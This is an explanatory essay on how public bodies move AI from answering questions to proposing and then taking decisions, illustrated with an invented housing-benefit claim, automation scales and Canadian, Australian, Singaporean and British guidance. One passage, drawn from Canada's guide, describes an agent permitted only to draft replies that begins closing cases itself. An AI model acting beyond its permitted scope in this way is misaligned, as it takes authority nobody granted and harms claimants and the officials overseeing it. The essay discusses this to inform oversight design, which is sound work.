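# AI in Public Bodies: Moving in Stages from Answering to Proposing, and Whether to Stop Before Full Automation

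## The stages from answering questions to acting alone

Public bodies make very large numbers of decisions about individual people, such as who receives a benefit, how much tax someone owes, and whether a builder gets a permit. Many of these bodies now use artificial intelligence (AI), first to look up rules and answer questions, and then to prepare decisions. Some governments plan to let AI systems decide and act without an official. Many lawyers, officials and researchers would stop at the stage where a person still approves each decision.

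In the first stage, answering, the AI responds when asked, and a person does everything that follows. In the second, proposing, the AI prepares a specific decision or action, which takes effect only if a person approves it. In the third, acting, the AI decides or acts without anyone approving the individual case, even if it is only sending a reminder. Full automation usually means that an official decision about a person or a firm takes effect with no human judgement in that case.

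The stages differ in who commits the agency, meaning whose act turns a draft into something that binds it. Product names are a poor guide to this, and a benefit office that buys an "agent" can infer very little from the word about whether its officials will still sign the decisions. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) surveyed the research literature and found no accepted definition of an "AI agent". Leading companies also differ in what they emphasize. OpenAI stresses that an agent accomplishes tasks independently, while Anthropic stresses that a language model directs its own process and use of tools.

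### One claim at three stages

Rosa Lind, an invented claimant, works part-time in a bakery and rents a flat for 900 a month. Her hours have fallen, so she applies to her city for housing benefit. In this example, the rules give her 500 a month at her income, or 380 if another adult lives in the flat, though an official may waive the reduction for a short stay. Rosa's brother has been sleeping on her sofa for two months, since his marriage ended. Calculating the benefit is simple, but deciding whether to waive the reduction requires discretion, an official's legal power to choose between lawful outcomes based on the circumstances of the case.

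In the answering stage, an official asks the AI whether a brother staying on the sofa counts as another adult. The AI has the question and the rulebook but no access to Rosa's file. It writes a paragraph that explains the rule and mentions the waiver. The official reads the file, telephones Rosa, settles on 500 and signs, which makes the decision binding on the agency. Rosa can challenge it just as she could before the office had any AI, and if the AI's paragraph was wrong, the official is responsible for the mistake. But if Rosa asks a chatbot on the city's website the same question, gets a wrong answer and never applies, she has no decision to appeal.

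In the proposing stage, the AI receives the whole file: the form, the tenancy agreement, the payslips, and an address register entry showing that the brother has given Rosa's flat as his address. It drafts the complete decision, with an award of 380, the calculation, a letter giving reasons and a payment order ready for release. The official can approve, change or reject the draft, and nothing reaches Rosa until then. The official's click commits the agency. Rosa can challenge the award, and she can now also ask whether the official considered the waiver or merely accepted the draft. That may be hard to establish. If the AI's summary left out the end of the brother's marriage, the official may never have seen it. An official can also be wrong to reject a draft. If the brother has moved in permanently, an official who rejects the draft and pays 500 has made a false override, which is the rejection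 of a correct proposal.

In the acting stage, the AI has the same file and permission to write to the payment system. It sets the award at 380, sends the letter and starts the payments within minutes. Nobody has looked at Rosa's case. The person who committed the agency did so months earlier, by deciding that the system could settle claims of this type. Rosa can still object, and the official who handles her objection will be the first person to consider her brother's circumstances. So only people who complain now get the waiver, which the law offers to everyone in her position. She may also want to challenge the choice to have the software treat a registered address as proof of residence, which affects every similar claimant.

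A Dutch agency went through nearly the same sequence with much older technology. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces the history of student grants in the Netherlands. Officials originally had great freedom to judge each applicant's ability and need. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and a girl could receive less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print the officials' decisions. Automating one step forced the department to standardise the steps before it, which left officials less room for judgement. By the early 1980s officials were still formally responsible for each assessment, but in practice they pressed a button to accept the computer's decision. A process is de facto automated when its formal approver accepts whatever the system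 proposes.

A new law in 1986 removed even the button. Staff typed in the forms, the computer decided and printed the result, and a person assessed the application only if the student objected. This changed little, because the approval had already become mostly a formality. The Netherlands automated traffic fines much faster. Until 1990, a police officer who stopped a speeding driver could let the driver off with a warning. Under the system introduced that year, cameras record the number plate and a central agency's computers issue a fixed fine, whatever the circumstances.

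Bovens and Zouridis describe the end point as a "system-level bureaucracy", where nobody handles individual cases and software designers make the choices that officials used to make. They limit their account to what they call decision-making factories, which process thousands of cases under detailed rules. They leave open whether teaching, nursing or policing would go the same way.

### Scales of automation

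Some time earlier, engineers had begun grading automation by how much of the work it left to a person. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, and asked how the operator's control changes with the degree of automation. The scale associated with their report has ten levels, from a person doing everything to a computer that acts without regard to the person. The middle levels matter most here. At the fifth, the computer carries out its chosen action if the person approves, while at the sixth it goes ahead unless the person stops it in time. For Rosa, an award at the fifth level would wait for a signature, while one at the sixth would go out on Friday unless somebody intervened.

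One ladder is too simple for most real work, and Sheridan later expressed surprise at how seriously people had taken the levels. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing it. A designer can automate each to a different degree. Rosa's city could fully automate collecting payslips and releasing payments and still leave the choice between 380 and 500 to an official. The paper also notes that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. For example, an official now checks a case that software has assembled instead of building it from the documents.

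Two recent scales apply this thinking to AI. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the role left to the user and illustrates them all with the same request for a report on the economic impact of generative AI.

1. As an operator, the user plans and drives the work, and the AI helps on request, for instance by summarising a document the user has open.
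2. As a collaborator, the user shares the planning and the work with the AI, can edit anything it produces and can take over at any time.
3. As a consultant, the user gives feedback and direction while the AI plans and carries out the work. The user can pause it or ask for changes but may have no means of taking over.
4. As an approver, the user hears from the AI only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants a signature for a consequential action.
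5. As an observer, the user can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch, and has no other control.

The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2026 for federal departments, describes four levels of autonomy, using the scheduling of a meeting as an example. At the "assistive" level, software suggests free times, and a person chooses one and sends the invitations. At the "semi-autonomous" level, the AI proposes a time and drafts an invitation for approval. At "high autonomy", a person asks for a meeting with three colleagues next week, and the AI books it, logs what it did and notifies the user. At "adaptive autonomy", the AI also monitors people's diaries for changes, proposes or makes new bookings within set limits, and refers exceptions to a person.

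| Stage | Canada's guide | Feng and colleagues | Where they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering | 1, assistive | 1, operator | A person plans the work and takes the action |
| Between answering and proposing | No counterpart | 2, collaborator; 3, consultant | No match |
| Proposing | 2, semi-autonomous | 4, approver | A person must approve, though Feng's approver sees only the consequential actions |
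| Acting | 3, high autonomy; 4, adaptive autonomy | 5, observer | No approval of each action, though Canada's level 4 still refers exceptions to a person |

Approval therefore sits second from the top on Feng and colleagues' scale and second from the bottom on the Canadian one, because the two scales measure different things. Feng and colleagues measure how much the user is still involved in the work, and an official who spends the day signing finished drafts is hardly involved. The Canadian levels measure how much the software can do by itself, which is rather little if it must wait for a signature. Both descriptions are accurate for the same office, so reporting a system as "level 2" is uninformative unless the department names the scale.

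When a person acts as approver, the AI takes many steps between signatures without asking, so somebody has to decide which steps are consequential enough to need approval. Feng and colleagues list this as an unsolved design problem, along with the risk that bored users will approve without looking.

### Permission and capability

These scales are better read as lists of options than as a measure of technical progress in which each better model moves up a level. What an organisation permits a system to do is separate from what the system is capable of doing. Feng and colleagues therefore treat autonomy as a design decision. A very capable AI can be told to consult its user before every action, while a program that can only use a calculator can run all day unsupervised.

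Employers also separate what staff can do from what they are allowed to do. A junior caseworker may be able to settle a claim but still need a supervisor's signature. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) draws this comparison in describing how the oil company ExxonMobil governs its AI. Reviewers first assess what a system can do, which sets a ceiling. They then choose a permitted level at or below that ceiling, based on the possible harm, whether anyone can reverse the action, and who will answer for it.

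The company runs two of its systems one level below what they are capable of. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could carry out the whole repair unaided, but a person approves the consequential steps because a badly chosen repair can corrupt other data further along. The other helps engineers who face about 20,000 field reports a year. It could carry out multi-step tasks under supervision, but the company restricts it to advice because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once it is down a well. Managers can also lower a system's permission level again without reassessing the technology. Because this is the company's account of its own practice, it is good evidence that separating permission from capability is workable, but it doesn't show how many errors this prevents.

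If a test showed that an AI decides housing claims as accurately as officials do, a city could give the AI more autonomy, but the test would not settle whether the city should let it decide the claims.

Permission also determines the human's role, which officials usually describe by reference to a "loop". Australia's Digital Transformation Agency distinguishes three positions. With a human in the loop, a person approves an action before it happens, and the agency's examples are payments, entitlements and mass notifications. With a human on the loop, the system acts while a person watches and can pause or override it. With a human out of the loop, people carry out periodic audits and check samples afterwards. The proposing stage needs a human in the loop. The acting stage can have a human on the loop or out of it, and the two may feel much the same to Rosa. A supervisor who watches several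 hundred awards go out in an hour can halt the run if the totals look odd, but will not notice a detail in her case such as the brother on the sofa.

The phrase "human in the loop" also has looser and stricter senses. The Government of Canada's glossary defines it as review and approval "at defined points", especially before higher-impact actions, so a system can do a good deal between those points without approval. The proposing stage matches the stricter sense, in which a person must approve each action before it happens.

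The value of approval, even in the strict sense, depends on how carefully the approver pays attention. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice despite evidence that it is wrong.

### What makes a public body highly accountable

Taking an AI through these three stages matters to more people when Rosa's city does it than when a shoe shop does, first because the city's power over Rosa comes from the law. In the Continental European tradition, as Bovens and Zouridis describe it, an administrative act must have a basis in law, the law must supply a standard for its content, and the administration must apply that law. The legislature gave the city the power to decide housing claims. Whether the city may pass that power to software is a legal question, and the answer depends partly on how each legal system defines an automated decision.

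The city also owes Rosa an explanation. Busuioc (2020), in *Accountable Artificial Intelligence*, uses a three-part definition of accountability: those who act must explain and justify their conduct to an outside forum, such as a court or a parliament; the forum can question and judge them; and they may face consequences. When an AI informs an official's decision, she argues, the account has to cover both how the system reached its output and what the official did with it. A letter that explains the figure of 380 covers only the first, at best. *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (2025), from the Australian public-law forum AUSPUBLAW, connects the duty to give reasons to a worry: when complex probabilistic methods distribute benefits and burdens, citizens may suspect that the outcome has no link to the known facts. Giving reasons is one way to answer that worry, though the demand for reasons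 has limits.

Reasons for a decision are more useful to people who can challenge it. Dutch law requires agencies to reconsider a decision when a citizen objects. The citizen can then appeal to an administrative court without a lawyer, but appeals correct errors only for the people who bring them.

Equal treatment is another duty, and it does not clearly favour either people or machines. The officials who gave a girl a smaller grant because she could sew treated like cases differently. A computer that applies one rule to everybody would not have done so, but it would repeat a mistaken rule in every case.

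Finally, Rosa cannot take her claim elsewhere, because only one city can pay her housing benefit. A bank that treats its customers badly loses some of them and has a reason to find out why. The city doesn't face that risk, so the pressure to correct mistakes has to come from objections, courts and elections, and it can come slowly. After the Dutch grants agency automated its decisions in 1986, complaints from students were rampant, but the agency took about ten years to reorganise. The agency that collected traffic fines at first left its telephone number off the penalty notice because its managers thought the public should not be able to reach it.

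## How public bodies are told to move AI from one stage to the next

The first reason to move in stages is that a mistake can do more harm as the AI takes on more of the work. Suppose the AI in Rosa's city misreads the rule on house guests. While it only answers questions, the official who asked loses a few minutes or, at worst, carries the mistake into a decision that Rosa can appeal. When the AI drafts decisions, the official can still catch the mistake before it reaches her. Once the AI sends out awards itself, the same mistake costs Rosa and every similar claimant 120 a month until they object. A city that expects its AI to make mistakes, but doesn't yet know which ones, has good reason to look for them while a person still makes the decisions that bind the agency.

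Each stage also produces evidence for the next. In the answering stage, the questions officials ask show where the rulebook is unclear. Once the AI drafts decisions, each draft can be compared with the decision the official signed, and where they differ, someone can check which was right. The Government of Canada makes a similar argument for giving agents narrow permissions, because this makes them easier to pilot and a department can widen the permissions as it gains experience with oversight.

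This evidence only partly shows how the AI will perform at the next stage. An AI that correctly explains the rule on guests may still misread a tenancy agreement, because it never had to read one to answer questions.

People who act for other people seem to work in stages too. *What human agency can teach us about designing agentic AI systems*, written by Downs for the British government's AI Studio, describes interviews with carers, advisers, teachers, birth doulas and charity workers. They tended to separate planning from doing, and to put a plan in a form that the other person could inspect, pause or abandon before committing to it. A draft decision waiting for a signature is a plan of that kind. The interviews are evidence about what makes people comfortable with delegation, not about how many errors working in stages prevents.

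### National guidance

Canadian guidance advises departments to make an AI agent read-only by default, so that it can view records and draft text, and to add the power to send, update or publish only for the step that needs it. It says a person should first confirm any action that changes a record, spends money or sends something out, unless the expected impact is "demonstrably low" and anyone can trivially reverse the action. In Rosa's city, the AI could read her file and draft the award without asking anyone, but it could not release the payment. The guidance is advisory, and Canada's binding rules on automated decisions are in a separate directive.

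The Government of Canada also wants departments to plan how much human checking a system will need and how they will provide the resources for it, because reviewers tire. For example, if a city decides 20,000 housing claims a year and an official spends ten minutes on each draft, reviewing takes about 3,300 hours, or two full-time officials. If the budget covers only half an official, each draft gets less than two and a half minutes.

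The Canadian guide uses the term "automation drift" for a gradual move away from the use that a department approved. Staff may begin to treat the AI's rankings as decisions, or the software may begin to act outside its task. In one of the guide's examples, an agent is permitted only to draft replies to clients. During a surge in demand, it begins to trigger the closure of cases because certain actions in the ticketing system automatically mark a case as resolved. The agent has then moved to the acting stage without anyone deciding that it should. The guide recommends that the department remove the agent's power to change a case's status, pause it automatically if it tries, and rehearse reopening the affected cases.

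On 4 June 2026, Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) announced an addendum on agents to the government's technical standard for AI. The agency wants a human in the loop to approve sensitive actions such as payments, but the example that DTA guidance offers as a general model is looser and has a human on the loop, who supervises live. The two positions are compatible if sensitive actions require approval and everything else requires only supervision.

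The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum statements* require oversight through a human in the loop or on the loop, but its background material also lists a third position, a human out of the loop. An agency that wanted to rely on sampling alone could read the background material as allowing this and the requirements as prohibiting it. The requirements are the safer guide because agencies must follow them.

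The Australian rule that most resembles a gate between stages bars agencies from going beyond early design or experiments until they have confirmed the quality, governance and security of their data. They must also have assessed the data as "fit for the level of autonomy", in the DTA's words. This is a sensible test for Rosa's address register, because an entry may be good enough to prompt an official to ask who lives in the flat but not nearly good enough to cut her award automatically. Agencies must also set minimum technical requirements for kill switches, and the DTA recommends building approvals into the decision logic so that agents cannot bypass them.

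Singapore's guidance covers companies as well as public bodies. The country's digital ministry (MDDI) announced it at Davos in January 2026 in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), and the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) has since revised it. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes an agent's "action-space" (the tools and systems it may use) from its autonomy (how freely it decides what to do with them). IMDA adapted the distinction from the World Economic Forum. A city could expand one without the other, for instance by letting the AI read more registers without letting it settle any claims.

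IMDA recommends human approval before high-stakes actions, before irreversible ones such as payments and messages, and whenever an agent behaves unusually. It says the approval request should be short and make the risk clear, and that for a high-risk action the organisation can require a written justification from the approver. If no supervisor is reachable, the system should refuse the action by default.

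IMDA wants organisations to roll agents out gradually, starting with trained users, safer tools or less important systems. Its public-sector example is GovTech, the agency that builds Singapore's digital services. In October 2025 GovTech gave AI coding agents to its own developers for use on systems outside critical infrastructure, and barred the agents from using a common standard to connect to outside tools. During this phase it built central logging and tested its safeguards. It is now extending the agents to developers in other agencies, with contractors to follow. To reduce the number of approval requests, it also let developers run agents inside a sandbox, an isolated environment where some commands need no approval. This works for software because the sandbox contains the damage, but it can't contain the damage from a wrong benefit payment once the money has been sent.

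A trial that Singaporean agencies ran with Google comes closer to Rosa's situation. They tested whether an agent that helps people apply for social assistance would leave out personal details that the application did not need. It included them in a significant number of cases. The testers' logs of its reasoning at every step showed that it sometimes treated the details as relevant and sometimes treated passing on all the information it had as a requirement. An applicant who reviews the form before it is submitted can delete them.

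British policy uses the slogan "Scan, Pilot, Scale". According to *The Prime Minister’s AI Exemplars programme* (Government Digital Service, 2025), the government looks for promising uses of AI, tests them in pilots, stops those that underperform and spreads those that work. These stages govern how many people use a tool, but not how much authority it has. A chatbot can go from a few hundred users to millions and remain in the answering stage, and a department could follow all the steps with a system that decides claims on its own.

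| | When a person approves first | What comes before wider use or authority | How to pull back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Actions that change records, send, publish or spend, with an exception for low-impact, easily reversed ones | Monitoring for consistent performance, and a new risk assessment when permissions change | A pause and off-switch outside the agent |
| Australia | Sensitive actions such as payments, entitlements and mass notifications | Data fit for the level of autonomy | Kill switches and rollback |
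| Singapore | High-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions | Gradual rollout, and possibly a full governance review for a change in autonomy | Halting the agent until a person has assessed it |
| United Kingdom, under Scan, Pilot, Scale | Left to each project | A successful pilot | Stopping projects that underperform |

All this guidance is much more specific about safeguards than about how much evidence should be required before an AI system moves to the next stage. The Canadian guidance states that the remaining risk may be lower "if performance remains consistent over time", but does not specify a number of cases.

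### What the British pilots have found

GOV.UK Chat uses the guidance on the British government's website to answer questions. GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports on two public pilots. In the first, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on a web version. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions over four weeks in a test version of the government's phone app.

Accuracy rose from 76% at the earliest benchmark to 90%, as measured by subject experts and automated tools. GDS counted an answer as accurate only if it met all the standards of published guidance, so many of the failures were answers that dealt with only part of a question. The tool answered 88% of the questions within its scope after GDS changed it to ask for clarification when a question was ambiguous. Answers took 10.7 seconds on average.

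GDS also reports that 73% of surveyed app users found the tool useful and 64% were satisfied. The app survey seems to have had 45 responses, and the percentages match 33 and 29 people, so the true share of users who find the tool useful could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 85%. The accuracy figures deserve more weight because GDS reviewed the answers to 1,338 in-scope questions in the app study alone.

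The tool went live quietly in the app on 26 March 2026 and officially on 14 May. By then more than 7,800 people had asked it more than 15,000 questions, and GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) says it was performing as well as in the recent pilot. In August, GDS's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) still called it experimental. Other governments are at a similar point. The US portal America.gov, launched in September, draws on more than 29,000 official sources but cannot yet file an application, according to The News International's *US launches America.gov, an AI chatbot for navigating federal services* (2026).

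In the next, more ambitious British project, Anthropic is helping the government build an assistant for job seekers, also under Scan, Pilot, Scale. It will give individual career advice, remember earlier conversations and direct people to suitable services. Users will control what it remembers and can opt out. According to Futurescot's *Anthropic to build and pilot a dedicated AI assistant tool*, the pilot was due to start later in 2026. No results appear to be public yet.

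Anthropic calls the new assistant "agentic", but most of what the company describes still belongs to the answering stage, since advising a job seeker to take a course doesn't commit anyone to anything. Even so, the results from GOV.UK Chat are a weak guide to how the new assistant will perform, because the assistant must give advice and remember personal information to be useful. GOV.UK Chat does not attempt to give advice, and it filters out personal information.

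### A rule for promotion and demotion

In *The Digital Apprentice*, Weber and Taneja (2026) propose the kind of rule that official guidance leaves out. They work for Pheo, which sells this sort of system. Their scheme gives an AI a separate level of autonomy for each skill instead of one overall level. In Rosa's city, the AI might calculate awards alone while an official still approved every judgement about who lives in a flat. Some companies already do something similar by type of task. In one of IMDA's case studies, the software firm Dayos lets its agent handle password resets, requires an engineer's approval for repairs to data connections, and bars the agent from security changes.

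Each skill starts in an observation period, in which the AI produces nothing. Once a person authorises it, the skill moves to a sandbox, where a supervisor reviews every draft. At the next level, the proposing stage, the AI drafts real work that a person must approve. At the top level, the AI acts under monitoring and a person steps in only for exceptions. For each promotion after the sandbox, the system divides its recent output into windows of equal size and calculates each window's correction rate, which is the share of outputs that a person had to correct.

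Suppose the city counts corrections in windows of 200 drafts for the skill of deciding who lives in a flat. Officials correct 18 drafts in the first window, then 11, 7 and 4, so the correction rate falls from 9% to 2%.

1. The current rate must be lower than the rate three windows earlier. Here 2% is lower than 9%, so the skill passes.
2. The current rate must be at or below a fixed ceiling. If the city has set this at 3%, the skill passes again.
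3. If the city has a validated way of scoring quality automatically, a set proportion of the drafts, say 95%, must reach an acceptable score.
4. A named manager must authorise the promotion, and the system must record it. The AI cannot promote itself, however good its figures are.

Demotion is deliberately easier than promotion. The system automatically moves a skill down if the correction rate rises above a second threshold or if the cases become too unlike those the AI has handled before. A single mistake does not trigger a demotion, because ordinary variation would then repeatedly move the skill up and down. To regain its level, the skill must meet all the conditions again and obtain a fresh authorisation. This difference makes sense for a public body because claimants lose money when a promotion is unjustified, while an unnecessary demotion takes up staff time.

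Taken literally, the formula's first condition blocks a skill that was flawless from the start from advancing, because a correction rate of zero cannot fall. And few people correct anything at the top level, so the city would have to keep checking a sample of awards to get the correction rate that the demotion rule needs.

The paper's experiment is also too small to support the rule, and it mostly tests whether structured guidance improves an AI's output. Weber and Taneja ran 40 to 60 prompts through each arrangement and had a second AI model score the results. Turning a professional's working methods into structured guidance raised the average score from 0.717 to 0.957. The score dropped to 0.930 when the topics changed, and switching technique brought it back to 0.957. Weber and Taneja did not measure whether skills that pass the promotion test then perform safely alone. The rule's structure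 is still useful, particularly the recorded authorisation, which gives a court or a parliament a person to question.

### How many clean cases are enough

In the example, the city could promote the skill after 800 drafts, about two weeks' work at 20,000 claims a year. With four corrections in the last 200 drafts, the true correction rate could still be as high as about 4.5%. A city would want a much lower rate for serious errors, such as a wrongful refusal that leaves someone unable to pay the rent, and it can work out how many cases it needs to check to show this.

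Suppose the AI makes a serious error in a fraction p of cases. The chance that n independent cases all turn out clean is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest error rate that a clean run leaves plausible, set this chance at 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. If the true error rate were above 3/n, an error-free run of this length would happen less than one time in twenty, so statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper bound.

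| Checked cases with no serious error | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Serious errors this allows in a million decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |

To show that the rate of serious errors is below 1 in 10,000, an agency needs about 30,000 cases without one. A single serious error along the way raises the requirement to about 47,000 cases. If the agency makes a million decisions a year, a rate below 1 in 10,000 still allows up to 100 serious errors annually. The true number may be much lower, or even zero, but 30,000 cases without a serious error can't show that.

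Officials also have to check the cases properly, or "no serious error" only means that nobody noticed one. At fifteen minutes each, 30,000 checks take 7,500 hours, nearly a year's work for five officials. Rosa's city would need eighteen months just to receive that many claims.

In the GOV.UK Chat pilot, for example, users made 508 attempts to trick the tool into giving an inappropriate or harmful answer, and its safeguards stopped all of them. By the same formula, the true success rate of such attempts could still be about 0.6%, or 1 in 170. It could be even higher, because the formula assumes independent cases, and one person's variations on the same trick are much closer to a single case.

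Benefit claims raise the same difficulty. If the software treats a registered address as proof of residence, it will be wrong about nearly every temporary guest, and checking claims from people who live alone will never reveal the error. A record of 30,000 clean cases might include only 40 with a temporary guest. Only those 40 would be evidence about claims like Rosa's, so the upper bound on the error rate for such claims would be about 7%.

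### Why the count starts again

An AI with a good record can therefore start making serious errors more often when the mix of cases changes, even if the software stays the same. For example, an AI might make a serious error in 1 of every 100,000 ordinary claims and in 1 of every 100 claims that involve a temporary guest. If guests feature in 0.5% of claims, the overall rate is about 0.6 in 10,000, well within the target. If rents then rise, more people stay with relatives, and the share reaches 5%, the overall rate rises to about 5 in 10,000. The earlier error count doesn't reflect this rate because it came from a different mix of claims.

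Replacing the model has a similar effect. A new version may be better on average and still fail on cases that the old one handled well, so 30,000 clean decisions by the old version don't show that the new one is reliable. The city can run the new version on its archive of past claims, which is quick and catches many problems, but the archive has the old mix of cases, and the developers may have tuned the system on it.

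Public bodies change their models fairly often. GOV.UK Chat has changed significantly since its first prototype in July 2023, as GDS's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) recounts, and now runs on Anthropic's models. GDS built it to allow upgrades to new models as they appear, and credits part of the rise in accuracy to better models. Upgrades improve the service, but they leave less time to collect evidence on each model. If Rosa's city replaced its model every six months, it would collect 10,000 cases between changes and could never show that a model's error rate was below about 3 in 10,000.

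Official guidance calls for reviews when an AI system or its work changes. IMDA advises organisations to decide in advance what triggers a review, including a model update, a changed tool or a shift in the kind of work, and suggests that a new model or a change in autonomy may need a full governance review. Under Canadian guidance, departments should reassess the risks when an agent's tools, data, permissions or scope change. Neither gives a figure for how much new evidence a review should require.

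### What approval rates hide

The easiest evidence to collect about an AI in the proposing stage is how often officials approve its drafts, but this rate depends on the officials as well as the AI. Suppose 50 of 1,000 drafts are wrong. Careful reviewers who catch all 50 will approve 95% of the drafts, while tired reviewers who catch only 10 will approve 99%. A rule that moves an AI to the next stage when officials make few corrections would therefore promote it faster if they checked its work less carefully.

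Weber and Taneja acknowledge this weakness in their formula. They recommend monitoring how engaged the reviewers are and running periodic "seeded checks", in which the organisation slips drafts with known errors into the queue. If officials catch 8 of 40 planted errors, they are finding about a fifth of the errors, and the 10 genuine errors they corrected suggest a total of about 50. The estimate is good only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones.

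IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers reject or change a proposal and how long they take, since a low rejection rate may indicate rubber-stamping and a short response time may indicate fatigue. Neither is conclusive, because an excellent AI also produces few rejections and experienced officials read quickly. Corrections can also make the AI look worse than it is, when a reviewer wrongly rejects or changes a correct draft.

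The underlying problem is that a reviewer who reads the proposal, such as "award: 380", before opening the file no longer judges the award independently.

### Shadow running

Shadow running removes that problem. The AI decides each case in parallel with an official who does not see its output. Only the official's decision takes effect, so the AI's mistakes cannot hurt anyone during the trial, and the agency gets two independent answers to compare.

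Suppose the city does this for 10,000 claims, and the AI and the officials disagree on 400. A panel of experienced staff reviews those 400 without knowing which answer came from the AI. It finds that the AI was wrong in 120 and the official in 250, and that in the other 30 both answers were lawful and the choice was a matter of discretion. The city may then wonder whether it is fair to demand no more than one error in 10,000 from the software when its officials make one in 40. One partial justification is that the software repeats its own mistakes, whereas officials make different mistakes from one another.

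The 9,600 claims on which the AI and the officials agreed need some checking too, because both can be wrong in the same way, particularly if the developers trained the AI on the officials' past decisions. If the panel samples 300 of these claims and finds no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is 1%, so there could still be up to 96 shared errors. The AI's total number of errors could therefore be anywhere from 120 to about 216.

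The Canadian guide recommends that human experts occasionally do an agent's tasks by hand, so that the department can compare the results and see whether the agent or the staff need retraining. The comparison is fairest if the experts have not seen the agent's work beforehand.

Shadow running saves no staff time while it lasts, and it takes up the panel's time as well. It also doesn't show what officials will do once they see the drafts, so the city would still want seeded checks when it moves to the proposing stage.

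### Whether authority can come back down

Critics of staging can object that each stage makes it hard to return to the one before. In the Netherlands, officials first used their judgement to decide student grants, then only pressed a button, and then did not even do that. The department did not go back. Some companies in IMDA's case studies also expect to move towards less human involvement. Dayos intends to reconsider automating some of its riskiest tasks as safeguards improve. Stability Solutions has employees vet outsiders' messages before they reach its public-facing agent, and expects this control to become unnecessary.

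Going back to an earlier stage is hard partly because staff lose skills. IMDA warns that when agents take over entry-level tasks, new staff lose the work they would have trained on, and there may be nobody who can carry out a critical process by hand when the agent fails. The Government of Canada adds that people who are out of practice are slower to notice when something is wrong, so human approval may become less reliable before anyone considers leaving that stage.

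Money can also make it hard to demote an AI. An agency that lets an AI settle a million claims a year will probably move or cut the posts of the people who used to settle them. If it then limits the AI to drafting, and each draft takes ten minutes of an official's time, it will need about 167,000 hours of work a year, or more than 100 full-time officials. The agency may be able to change the AI's permissions in a second, as ExxonMobil's managers can with theirs, but it can't recruit and train 100 people that fast. Claims would pile up, and the agency would face intense pressure to restore the AI's authority.

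An agency that went straight to automation would find it at least as hard to turn back, so the objection does not rule out staging. But a demotion rule only works if the agency still has staff who can take the work back. An agency could keep a fixed share of claims for officials to decide from scratch, without seeing the AI's answer. This would preserve their skills and supply the comparisons that shadow running needs. It would also use up some of the savings that justified the automation, and a finance ministry may well ask why the agency is paying people to do work that a machine already does.

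### From a pilot to a whole country

Pilots may also poorly predict what happens at scale. People who join a pilot are often unusually willing, and the staff who run it pay close attention. Early figures from GOV.UK Chat are mildly reassuring, since performance held up when the tool went from 641 invited testers to 7,800 ordinary app users. But GDS had not publicised the tool during those weeks, so those users had found it by themselves.

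Civil Service World's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* cites the government's figure of around 100,000 calls a day to some call centres, up to half of them about matters the tool could handle. Fifty thousand questions in a day would be nearly twice the total from both pilots. An error too rare to appear in the pilots could then occur every day.

People also behave differently when they have something to gain. The users who tried to trick GOV.UK Chat could at most have obtained an embarrassing answer. A system that releases payments would attract people who want the money, and they would learn from one another which documents and phrases get a claim approved. A pilot with a few hundred honest claimants would not reveal this. Officials' behavior changes too, because a reviewer with 20 drafts a day in a trial may have 200 after the launch.

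A sensible response is to treat expansion as part of the test, adding a limited number of users or offices at each step and having someone keep checking a sample. GovTech's phased rollout follows this pattern, and the DTA regards continuous evaluation as essential for systems that rely on people to intervene only when necessary. But gradual expansion gives less protection against mistakes that take a long time to discover. A claimant whom the AI wrongly refuses in March may not win an appeal until the following year, and by then the city may have expanded the system several times because its record looked clean.

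## Arguments for keeping a human decision

Some arguments for keeping a human decision are provisional, because they lapse once the AI is accurate enough. A city that relies on a provisional argument can test it, for instance by shadow running, and should drop it if the results are good enough. Other arguments are permanent, because they hold at any level of accuracy.

People who run public services make both provisional and permanent arguments for keeping a human decision. In interviews for *Fault Lines* (2026), a study of AI in the British public sector, one participant said "We don't believe at the moment that AI should be used" for decisions that affect benefit payments or claims. Another said "I don't ever want it to replace and make decisions" that ought to involve people. The second participant gave the example of a social worker who had used Copilot, an AI assistant, to summarise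 an assessment. The summary described something completely different, and if she had not read it, her client might have received the wrong care plan. But this example supports only a provisional argument, because a more reliable assistant would remove that danger.

The provisional argument is that officials should keep checking an AI's drafts because an agency should use the procedure that produces the fewest serious errors, and at present this check leaves fewer than the AI would make alone. That may be true for only some tasks. It can also stop being true as the AI improves, even if officials remain as good as ever, because a reviewer of nearly perfect drafts has few errors left to catch and can still add some by overriding correct ones.

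One way to find the permanent arguments is to ask what Rosa could still object to if her city's AI almost never misread a document or a rule.

### Responsibility

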